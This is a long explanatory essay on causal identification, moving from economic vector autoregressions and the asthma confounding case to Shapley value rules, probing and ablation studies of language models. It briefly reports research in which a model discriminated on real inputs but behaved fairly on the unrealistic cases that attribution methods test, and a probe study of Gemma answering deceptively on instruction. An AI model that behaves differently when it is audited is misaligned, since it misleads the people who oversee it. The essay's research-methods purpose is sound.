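In the first analyst's model, a one-point rise in the rate raises output by 0.5 in the same month, and output has no effect on the rate. In the second analyst's model, output affects the rate, but not the reverse. The variances and covariance of the rate and output are exactly the same in both models.

The analysts could also allow both effects at once. Let a be the effect of output on the rate and b the effect of the rate on output, and keep the assumption that the underlying shocks are uncorrelated. Then every pair of values that satisfies

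b = (0.5 − a) ÷ (1 − 0.5a)

fits the data perfectly.

| Assumption | Effect of output on the rate (a) | Effect of the rate on output (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate first | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output first | 0.5 | 0 |
| The central bank raises the rate one for one with output | 1 | −1 |

The last row is the most worrying, because even the sign has changed. Suppose higher interest rates reduce output, but the central bank raises rates when output is strong. The two can still rise together, and an analyst who placed the interest rate first would conclude that raising rates makes the economy grow.

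With more variables, the number of missing facts grows quickly. For n variables, the covariances and variances of the residuals supply n(n+1)/2 different numbers, while the matrix that links residuals to underlying shocks has n² unknown entries. Stock (2015), in *Structural Vector Autoregressions*, subtracts one from the other:

n² − n(n+1)/2 = n(n−1)/2

The analyst therefore has to supply at least one restriction for two variables, 15 for six and 45 for ten, and more if some of them overlap. These restrictions usually come from "economic theory, stylized facts, or intuition", according to *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025). Putting the variables in order is convenient because it supplies all the restrictions at once. But ten variables have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and different orders can give different answers.

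Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, show how such choices can change a real estimate. They used American data on inflation, unemployment and the interest rate from 1960 to 2000 to estimate what happens after the central bank unexpectedly raises the rate by one percentage point. This required assuming a rule that the bank follows, and two rules that were almost the same gave different results from the same data. If the bank reacts to the past year's inflation and unemployment, the rise causes a mild slowdown, adding about 0.2 points to unemployment, mostly in the third year. If the bank reacts to forecasts for the year ahead, the rise causes a sharp recession, adding 0.5 points to unemployment within a year, and inflation ends up falling further.

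Analysts often justify placing prices before the interest rate by arguing that shops change their prices slowly. Uhlig (2017), in *Shocks, Sign Restrictions, and Identification*, finds this hard to defend. Prices react to some news within the month, or their residuals would be zero, and it is unclear why they would not also react to news about interest rates. When Uhlig applied the usual order to American data from 1959 to 2015, a surprise rise in the interest rate appeared to push prices up for years, which few economists believe. An analyst could keep trying other variables and orders until the odd result disappears, but Uhlig advises using an ordering only if you are prepared to "live or die" by its implications. Someone who tries several ways of dividing up a network and publishes the one with the most sensible diagram is doing the same kind of search, and should at least report the others.

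### Weaker assumptions leave many answers

Exact restrictions are hard to defend, so an analyst may prefer to assume less. Uhlig's method restricts only the signs of effects, for example by assuming that supply curves slope up and demand curves slope down. Most people will accept these assumptions, but many different answers are consistent with them. In the example with two series, suppose the analyst assumes only that a higher rate does not raise output and that higher output does not lower the rate. Then, however much data the analyst collects, a can be anything from 0.5 to just under 2, and the effect of the rate on output can be anything from zero to an arbitrarily large fall.

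Sign restrictions can also be wrong without any visible sign of error. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that false sign restrictions may still yield answers, none of which is the true one. Finding a causal model that satisfies all of an analyst's requirements is therefore not evidence that the requirements are correct.

In 2005 Uhlig applied the method to monetary policy. He looked for any shock that raises the interest rate while lowering prices and the amount of money for some time, and placed no restriction on output. The data were compatible with output rising or falling, though if anything, tighter policy seemed to raise it.

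Wolf (2018), in *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks*, found a likely reason by testing the method on artificial economies, where Wolf knew the true effects and the imaginary analyst had unlimited data. In these economies, tighter monetary policy reduced output. It was the only single shock that moved the interest rate and inflation in opposite directions, but combinations of other shocks can have the same signs, so an analyst using the sign restrictions can mistake such a combination for tighter policy. The table works through one example, using the equations and a set of parameters from Wolf's simplest model and leaving out a common scale factor.

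| Shock | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises by 4 units | +4.0 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Supply rises by 1 unit | +1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Both together | +5.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Monetary policy tightens by 1 unit | −1.0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

The boom in demand and supply lowers inflation and raises the interest rate, so it passes the test for a monetary policy shock. Wolf describes such combinations as "masquerading" as monetary policy. An analyst who mistakes this combination for a monetary policy shock will report that tighter policy causes a boom.

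Wolf also shows why the wrong answers can look probable. Analysts usually assume in advance that every possible combination of shocks is equally probable. Demand and supply shocks are much larger than monetary ones in these economies, so they drive output in most of the combinations that pass the test. With unlimited data, the probabilities within the set of surviving answers come entirely from the initial assumption of equal probability, though a reader who sees that output "probably" rises is unlikely to realize this.

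Uhlig acknowledges that the method has to rule out combinations of other shocks, and says that this requirement deserves much more scrutiny. Wolf's artificial economies reproduce the pattern that Uhlig found, but they do not prove that such combinations produced it in the real economy. They also suggest that it helps a great deal to add the assumption that the central bank does not cut rates in response to higher output. Using an outside instrument, such as the movement of interest rates around a central bank's announcements, also works well. The old assumption that output cannot respond immediately rules out most of these combinations too, but it makes the early effects of policy look too small.

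Economists have also restricted long-run effects, for example by assuming that a change in the money supply cannot permanently affect output. In *When Do Long-Run Identifying Restrictions Give Reliable Results?*, Faust and Leeper (1997) prove that, without further strong restrictions, any test of whether a given effect is zero is no more likely to reject that hypothesis when it is false than it is, at worst, when it is true. A larger sample does not help, because the distant future is hard to estimate from any finite record.

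These disputes continue. *How Large are Monetary Policy Effects?* (2026) revisits a 2018 analysis and adds assumptions about the constant terms in its equations, which most readers would skip. With those assumptions, the estimated role of monetary policy is much larger.

### Why economists make assumptions anyway

Analysts still need to make assumptions. Without any, they can describe and forecast, but they cannot predict the effect of a tariff that no one has tried. Koopmans argued that statistics without theory can find regularities in the data but cannot uncover the behaviour that produced them. With a more detailed theory, analysts can answer more questions from the same data. Economists call this approach structural modelling.

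*The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) reviews a book by the economist Kenneth Wolpin that defends using theory to draw inferences from data. The best example is Progresa, an experiment in Mexico that paid some families to keep their children in school. Wolpin and Petra Todd built a model of how families decide about schooling and having children, and fitted it only to families who were not offered the money. The model then predicted fairly accurately how the payments affected the families who were offered them. A structural model of retirement also predicted how a large company's staff would respond to a temporary incentive to retire, and did so much better than models without a theory of how people decide.

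Rust mostly agrees with Wolpin but thinks Wolpin's defence leaves out some serious problems. Analysts often cannot use data to choose between competing theories without adding arbitrary assumptions, for instance about the exact shape of an equation. Rust also finds few clear cases in which structural models have measurably improved policy. Sceptics such as Charles Manski complain that researchers present exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions. Rust adds that the economists Angrist and Pischke might credit the experiment itself in the Mexican case. They quote a colleague's remark that Progresa is the reason thirty countries now make similar payments.

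Both sides have a point, and the Mexican study shows how to satisfy them. Todd and Wolpin made strong assumptions and used them to predict the result of an intervention that was not in the data used to fit their model, so the prediction could have failed. Passing such a test supports a model much better than closely fitting the data used to build it. When no such test is available, an analyst can report every answer that the stated assumptions allow. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies this approach to policy by starting from all the causal structures that fit both the data and the restrictions the policymaker is willing to accept. It treats a single answer as a special case.

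### What carries over to neural networks

An interpretability researcher with a model's parameters is in a far better position than any economist.

| | A national economy | A trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | Economists have to propose them | The parameters and the code give them exactly |
| Order of events | Often an assumption within a month or quarter | Known from the architecture |
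| Setting one variable by hand | Rarely possible, and other things change too | Possible for any activation |
| Repeating the same case | Impossible | Possible with the same prompt and the same random choices |
| Variables of interest | Mostly prices, quantities and rates that statistical offices publish | Often concepts, such as refusal, that someone has to locate in the activations |

Suppose two activations, one in layer 3 and one in layer 7, have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. While the model processes a given word, layer 3 runs before layer 7, so no arrow can point from layer 7 back to layer 3. The researcher can also change the activation in layer 3 and run the rest of the network. If the activation in layer 7 doesn't change, the covariance must come from something that affects both.

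When a model generates text, each word it writes becomes part of its input, so a late layer can influence an early layer at the next word. A diagram that ignores word positions may then need arrows in both directions between layers. Labeling each activation with its position as well as its layer removes this loop.

The problem returns in the last row of the table, because the architecture fixes the order of the activations but the analyst chooses which activations stand for which concept. One example is the explanation "the model recognises that a request is harmful, and this makes it refuse". Information about harm may build up over many layers, and so may the tendency to refuse. An analyst who measures harm at layer 10 and refusal at layer 20 will draw an arrow from harm to refusal. If the same analyst had found the clearest signal of refusal at layer 10 and of harm at layer 20, the order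 of the layers would have permitted only the opposite arrow.

The number of restrictions economists are missing, n(n−1)/2, is also the number of independent angles needed to specify a rotation in n dimensions. The two match because the causal models that fit a VAR equally well differ by a rotation of their shocks. The choice of axes for a network's activations has the same freedom wherever no operation favours one set of axes. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in its running list at each position, so specifying a rotation takes 294,528 angles. In economics, the choice of rotation changes the predicted effect of a policy that no one can try out, whereas a researcher can push a network's activations along any direction and watch the result. Being able to do this does not make the direction a natural part of the mechanism.

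Impostors like Wolf's can also appear in explanations of AI models. Suppose someone claims to have found the direction for "recognising harm" because adding it makes the model refuse more and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. This test restricts only the signs of the effects. A direction that mixes general caution with a tendency to avoid long answers might also pass. A more demanding test would also require the model to keep answering harmless requests, just as an extra assumption about the central bank removed many of Wolf's impostors.

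Another problem with grouping is that the grouped parts may behave differently. Faust and Leeper note that an estimated "supply shock" has to combine oil prices, the supply of labour and changes in productivity. These affect the economy differently, and in a small model the estimated supply shock can even include some demand. A named group of attention heads may likewise contain parts that do different things. Its measured effect then depends on which parts the chosen prompts activate, and may not hold for other prompts.

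Even the meaning of an intervention is less clear in a network than in an economy. Central banks raise interest rates, so "what happens if the rate goes up by one point?" is a question about something that occurs in the world. Setting an activation to zero, however, may put the network into a state that no prompt would produce.

An analyst can label each arrow in an explanation by whether its direction comes from the order of computation, an intervention, or an assumption. For arrows between concepts, the analyst should also say how they chose the activations that represent each concept and whether another reasonable choice would reverse or remove the arrow.

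All of this requires access to the model's parameters. An outside reviewer who can only send prompts and read replies can still run experiments on the input, but cannot check an arrow between two internal steps. A reviewer who needs to rely on such an arrow must get access to the activations, or specify an intervention and ask the developer to run it.

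## Rule out common causes before reading an association as an effect

One thing can happen before another without causing it, because something else may cause both. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* gives the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which both rise in hot weather. A model trained on such figures may predict more drownings when someone raises the ice cream input, but closing the ice cream stalls wouldn't prevent any drownings. The heat is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together although neither causes the other.

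A simple formula gives the size of the error. Suppose an outcome y depends on a variable x, which the analyst studies, and on another variable z, which the analyst leaves out:

y = ax + bz + noise

Suppose also that z is typically d units higher when x is one unit higher, so that z = dx + remainder. Substituting this for z gives

y = (a + bd)x + everything else

If the noise and the remainder are unrelated to x, an analyst who compares y with x alone will estimate a + bd instead of a:

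estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable × its association with the variable studied)

For ice cream the true effect is zero, so the estimate consists entirely of the part in brackets.

### How asthma appeared to lower the risk of death

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients.

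Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose asthma adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death, intensive care removes 6, and patients with asthma receive intensive care 70 percentage points more often. A model that has no record of intensive care will then show an asthma effect of

2 + (−6 × 0.7) = −2.2 percentage points

| Invented numbers | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
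| Risk of death without intensive care | 12% | 14% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 10% | 80% |
| Average risk of death | 11.4% | 9.2% |

The model does predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, but it is wrong to conclude that asthma protects them. A hospital that drew this conclusion might send asthma patients home, depriving them of the care that was keeping them alive. With these numbers, the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the gap in care exceeds a third, since 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33.

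Intensive care is not strictly a common cause here, because patients receive it as a result of their asthma. The formula still applies, since d measures only an association, whichever way the causation runs. But because asthma leads to intensive care, a patient with asthma does have a lower risk as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way. The −2.2 is wrong only as an answer to the project's question, which was how much danger a patient would be in without being admitted.

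The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each one as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

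The graph made the pattern easy to find, but explaining it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. None of the model's 46 features recorded intensive care, so the graph would look the same if asthma were protective. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to read such models causally because they are so easy to understand. They add that the graphs can change when someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model, as one would expect from the omitted-variable formula.

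This also affects how to repair the model. Caruana and colleagues propose setting the asthma score to zero, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not work as well, because the model could learn part of the same association from wheezing, which is also a feature. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

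*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* proves that, under strict conditions, changing a feature in a model changes the average prediction exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. One condition is that the data include every direct cause, but the pneumonia data did not record intensive care. The paper also has a weaker result, in which a recorded feature can substitute for a missing cause if it leads to that cause. Asthma would qualify because it leads to intensive care. This weaker result only covers whether a feature is linked to a cause, so a doctor could not tell from it that the effect has the wrong sign for an admission decision.

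### Shapley values when the inputs are related

Feature attribution requires a similar choice about how to handle omitted variables. SHAP compares predictions with and without an input, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst needs a rule for filling in the missing value. The resulting scores are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

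The conditional rule fills the gap with values from cases that match the known inputs. The interventional rule draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. If S is the set of known inputs, the two rules are

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X), given that the inputs in S have their known values

interventional: v(S) = average of f with the inputs in S set to their known values and the rest drawn from the population

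*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a function that uses only one of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The input x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The table shows how the prediction is explained when both inputs are 1.

| Known inputs | Average prediction, conditional | Average prediction, interventional |
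|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for x₁** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Credit for x₂** | **0.25** | **0** |

An input's credit is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over the two possible orders. Under the conditional rule, x₂ raises the prediction by 0.5 if it comes first, because x₁ can be inferred from it, and by nothing if it comes second, so its credit is 0.25. Under the interventional rule, x₂ never raises the prediction, so its credit is 0.

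The rules disagree only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not, which is an omitted-variable problem. The true effect of x₂ is 0, but it appears to be 0 + (1 × 1) = 1 because the omitted x₁ has an effect of 1 and an association of 1 with x₂. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a variant in which a common cause produces both inputs and x₂ may be an imperfect copy of x₁. If x₂ matches x₁ 90% of the time, the conditional rule gives 0.3 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂.

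Another definition of importance, from *Null importance*, counts an input as irrelevant if the best possible predictions are just as good without it. By that definition, x₁ is irrelevant even though it is the only input the function uses, because an analyst could predict equally well from the copy.

#### For and against each rule

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional rule is the right one for explaining an algorithm. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related, so an analyst can change one input and hold the others fixed without any causal knowledge of the world. The rule also never assigns credit to an input that the program ignores.

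The main objection to the interventional rule is that it tests the model on impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model whose third input is the product of the other two. The rule may combine values of 2 and 3 for the first two inputs with a third value of −1 taken from another case. The training data contained no such inputs, but the model's predictions for them still affect the explanation. Someone can exploit this to hide discrimination. The paper describes research in which a model discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that the attribution method used, so the explanation made it look fair.

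The conditional rule uses realistic cases and can reveal indirect influence. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional rule still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. The rule is useful to an auditor who suspects that a model depends on a sensitive characteristic through proxies, but it misleads a reader who takes the credited features as a list of what the model uses.

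Adding a second exact copy of x₁ to the example lowers the credit for x₁ under the conditional rule from 0.25 to about 0.17, although the function hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore give different results. The conditional rule is also much harder to compute, because it requires estimating how the remaining inputs are distributed given every possible subset of inputs.

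Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and tested this on two problems. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. They then took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. Each test suits the ranking that did better on it, since the loan test measured changes in the model's prediction and the gene test measured relations in the data.

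*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two rules agree only if the inputs are independent, and describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in the method. Many users probably don't know that they have made this choice. Recent versions of the widely used program TreeSHAP apply the interventional rule by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

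#### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) objects that both rules ignore how the inputs affect each other in the world. Suppose a model that predicts bicycle rentals uses only the temperature, which is 13 °C on both an autumn day and a winter day. The interventional rule explains the two predictions identically, although 13 °C is unusually warm for winter. It also gives the season no credit, even though the season affects rentals by changing the temperature.

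Causal Shapley values fill in the missing inputs based on how they would change if someone set the known ones in the world. This requires a causal graph of the inputs, and the data may not be enough to choose one. Heskes and colleagues compare four graphs that produce the same data, with a model that uses only x₂. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers: the prediction equals x₂, both inputs are 1, their averages are 0, and x₂ is on average 0.8 when x₁ is 1.

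| Graph that the analyst assumes | Causal credit for x₁ | Causal credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | 1 |
| Each causes the other | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the conditional rule, x₁ gets a credit of 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.6 for all four graphs. With the interventional rule, they get 0 and 1. If x₁ causes x₂, an analyst can also choose to give x₁, as the root cause, all the credit for its indirect effect, which changes the split to 0.8 and 0.2.

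With this method, an analyst who knows that seasons change temperatures, and not the reverse, can include that knowledge in the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues also allow for partial knowledge. But if the analyst guesses the graph, the explanation will look causal because of the guess. For a claim about what a trained model computes, the interventional rule is the better default, together with a check on how far the filled-in cases are from real ones. A causal Shapley value is a claim about the world as well as the model, so anyone who publishes one should also publish the graph and show the results under other plausible graphs.

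### Information that a network holds but does not use

The function that ignores its second input also illustrates confounding inside a neural network. Suppose an early layer computes whether a request is harmful. A later layer retains a copy of the result, but the model's refusal depends on the early layer through a different route. A probe on the copy will decode harm accurately, and the copy will predict refusal, but changing the copy won't affect refusal. Barez and colleagues use "leftover" to describe information that remains from earlier processing but that later computation doesn't use.

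Statisticians usually handle a confounder by measuring it and holding it fixed. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do something similar for language models in *Beyond Decodability*. A probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may only be detecting the identity of each word, since many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs. Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the probe and predict the activations from features that include word meaning and grammar. They then remove one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If removing grammar makes it worse, the activations contain something about grammar that the word features do not explain. The researchers found that grammar and vocabulary each improved the prediction beyond what the other contributed. They acknowledge that their method cannot show what the model does with the information.

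An analyst can hold only so much fixed. A doctor who compares patients of the same age and with the same symptoms will usually find some who received a drug and some who did not. But in a network without randomness, the prompt determines every activation, so holding the whole prompt fixed leaves no variation in the activation to compare. Adjusting for a few named features leaves some variation, but the analyst then has to assume that those features include every confounder that matters. Unlike the doctor, the analyst can change the activation directly, by ablation or patching.

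#### Experiments on what is encoded and what is used

Researchers can train a model on a task for which some information is useless, then look for that information in the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, all the main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on a model trained on this version still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

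Most of this information came from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. When the researchers used random word representations instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The models were small and of types that predate transformers, but the result shows that a probe can find information that does not help the model with its training task.

The layers where a probe can read a variable can differ from the layers where that variable affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the same positions changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count in them.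 Someone who used probe accuracy to decide where to look would have missed the middle layers.

Another approach is to remove the decoded information and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models, but the removal can damage other things too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on BERT, an older language model, with the original removal method and two more precise ones. It compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.1% before any removal.

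| Information removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection, a newer method | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed word classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad word classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 8.7%, but removing random directions lowered it even further, so the drop is no evidence that BERT uses those relations. With the newer method, removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing grammatical relations lowered it by about 15 percentage points. This is much better evidence that BERT uses the relations, even though the effect is far smaller.

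*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

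Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for those that matched only the probe. The probe's features therefore had some influence on the answers, but matching the probe was a poor guide to how much influence a feature had. Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False", whether or not that was correct, so it did not make the model more honest.

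#### What probe studies do about it

Many recent studies test for associations and effects separately. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model's activations contain information about later events in a story, and separately reports whether steering changes which events the model writes. The distinction matters for claims that a model is planning. Activations may contain information about a later event because the model is preparing for it, or only because the same information helps predict the current word.

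*Before the Choice* (2026) also deals with claims about what a model represents in advance. Because the input determines the activations, a probe can find only information that was already available from the input in some form. The paper's definition of its target therefore includes a comparison with how well other methods can reconstruct the same information. A probe that predicts a model's choice is less impressive if a simple classifier can predict the choice equally well from the prompt.

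Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. Their judgement depended partly on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use in a weaker sense. A reader can avoid this ambiguity by replacing the verb with the measurement. For example, "the model encodes deception at layer 20" becomes "a classifier can predict from layer 20 whether the answer is deceptive", which makes clear that nobody has yet shown that the model uses this information.

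## Intervene, and check whether other components would do as well

Changing an activation can show whether the model uses the information in it. But the result depends on what the analyst replaces the activation with, and if changing one component changes the answer, changing many others may do so too.

### What to put in the activation's place

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses four kinds of intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 when a model answers a question about France, 2.4 when the question is about Sweden, and 2.5 on average over many such questions.

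| Intervention | New value | What the analyst compares with the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | A model in which the neuron contributes nothing |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | A model in which the neuron has the same typical value on every question |
| Resampling | 2.4, if the other question happens to be the one about Sweden | A model in which the neuron holds what it would hold for another question |
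| Activation patching | The value from a question chosen for the purpose | A model in which the neuron holds what it would hold for that particular question |

Zero ablation changes this neuron's activation by 2.6, while mean ablation changes it by only 0.1. If later layers depend on a steady input of about 2.5, zeroing the neuron will damage the answer even though the neuron carries almost no information about France. Mean ablation and resampling leave the steady part in place, so they test for information that differs between questions.

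*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions of patching. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the relevant information. Putting a component's corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs that component, while putting its clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. A component can be enough without being needed if another component does the same job.

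Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these interventions on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that is otherwise identical. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is halfway between them, then replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 is the statement's normal activation, −1 is its partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Suppose the neuron is at 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Zeroing it gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past the false statement's activation at −1. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, so the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than before. An analyst who thinks of zeroing as deletion would not expect either result. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still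 be large when a pair's activations are similar, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

### Backups and counterweights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains about the simplest possible example of redundancy. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is

Y = A OR B

Zeroing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Zeroing both fixes the output at 0. An analyst who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters.

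In the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", three attention heads, the main name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three, and the gap between the two names' scores fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held these eight backup heads at their ordinary outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it means that an ablation measures a component's contribution minus whatever other components add to compensate.

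Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that other components partly make up for the loss of many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B, but that ablating these heads still has a small, noticeable effect.

A backup may switch on when the main component fails. Another possibility is that a counterweight, which normally pushes against the main component, pushes less once the main component is gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 name task to two heads that normally suppress names. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was there all along. In their account, a downstream component's contribution follows a straight line,

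contribution = baseline + γλ

where γ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements as true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of the doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights. This is good evidence that much of self-repair is gradual, but it comes from two narrow tasks, and a smooth curve would fit almost as well as a line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both processes in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve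 earlier text, the backup response grew and the suppression fell almost to zero.

With either explanation, testing components one at a time in the intact model can miss the backups. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each remaining head both with and without the name movers in place, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC was only 0.40, so the backups are specific to the name movers. However, the analyst has to identify the main components first. The ranking also agreed only weakly with measured repair across four kinds of mechanism (average rank agreement 0.12).

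### How much of a group is necessary

In a 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire described a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers correctly with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. These results don't show whether all 18 neurons in the group are necessary, or whether other neurons would do as well. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, and did not test Goodfire's group. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

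#### Twelve neurons that pass the usual tests

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when zeroed, and measured the margin, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong options.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 neurons | The margin falls by 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons | Almost no change |
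| Predict each subset's effect by adding up the effects of its neurons | Almost perfect (R² = 0.99) |
| Reword the questions | The subsets keep almost the same ranking (correlations of 0.96 to 1.00) |
| Zero the same neurons on ten new questions | The margin falls by 24% |
| Replace the neurons' values with values from other capital questions | The margin changes by about 1% or less |

The last result removes most of the reason to believe in a "capital city" mechanism, which the first five seemed to support strongly. The neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions, so they were nearly the same on every question. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained anything specific to Paris or Stockholm. The random-neuron control could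 not reveal this because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

#### Two-step questions

The second study used questions with an intermediate answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those that each model answered correctly with enough confidence. Yavuz then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. An answer "flips" when the model now ranks the intermediate answer, here Simba, above the correct one.

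| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Patching the 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The model's written answer then starts with the intermediate answer | 9 | 9 | 8 |
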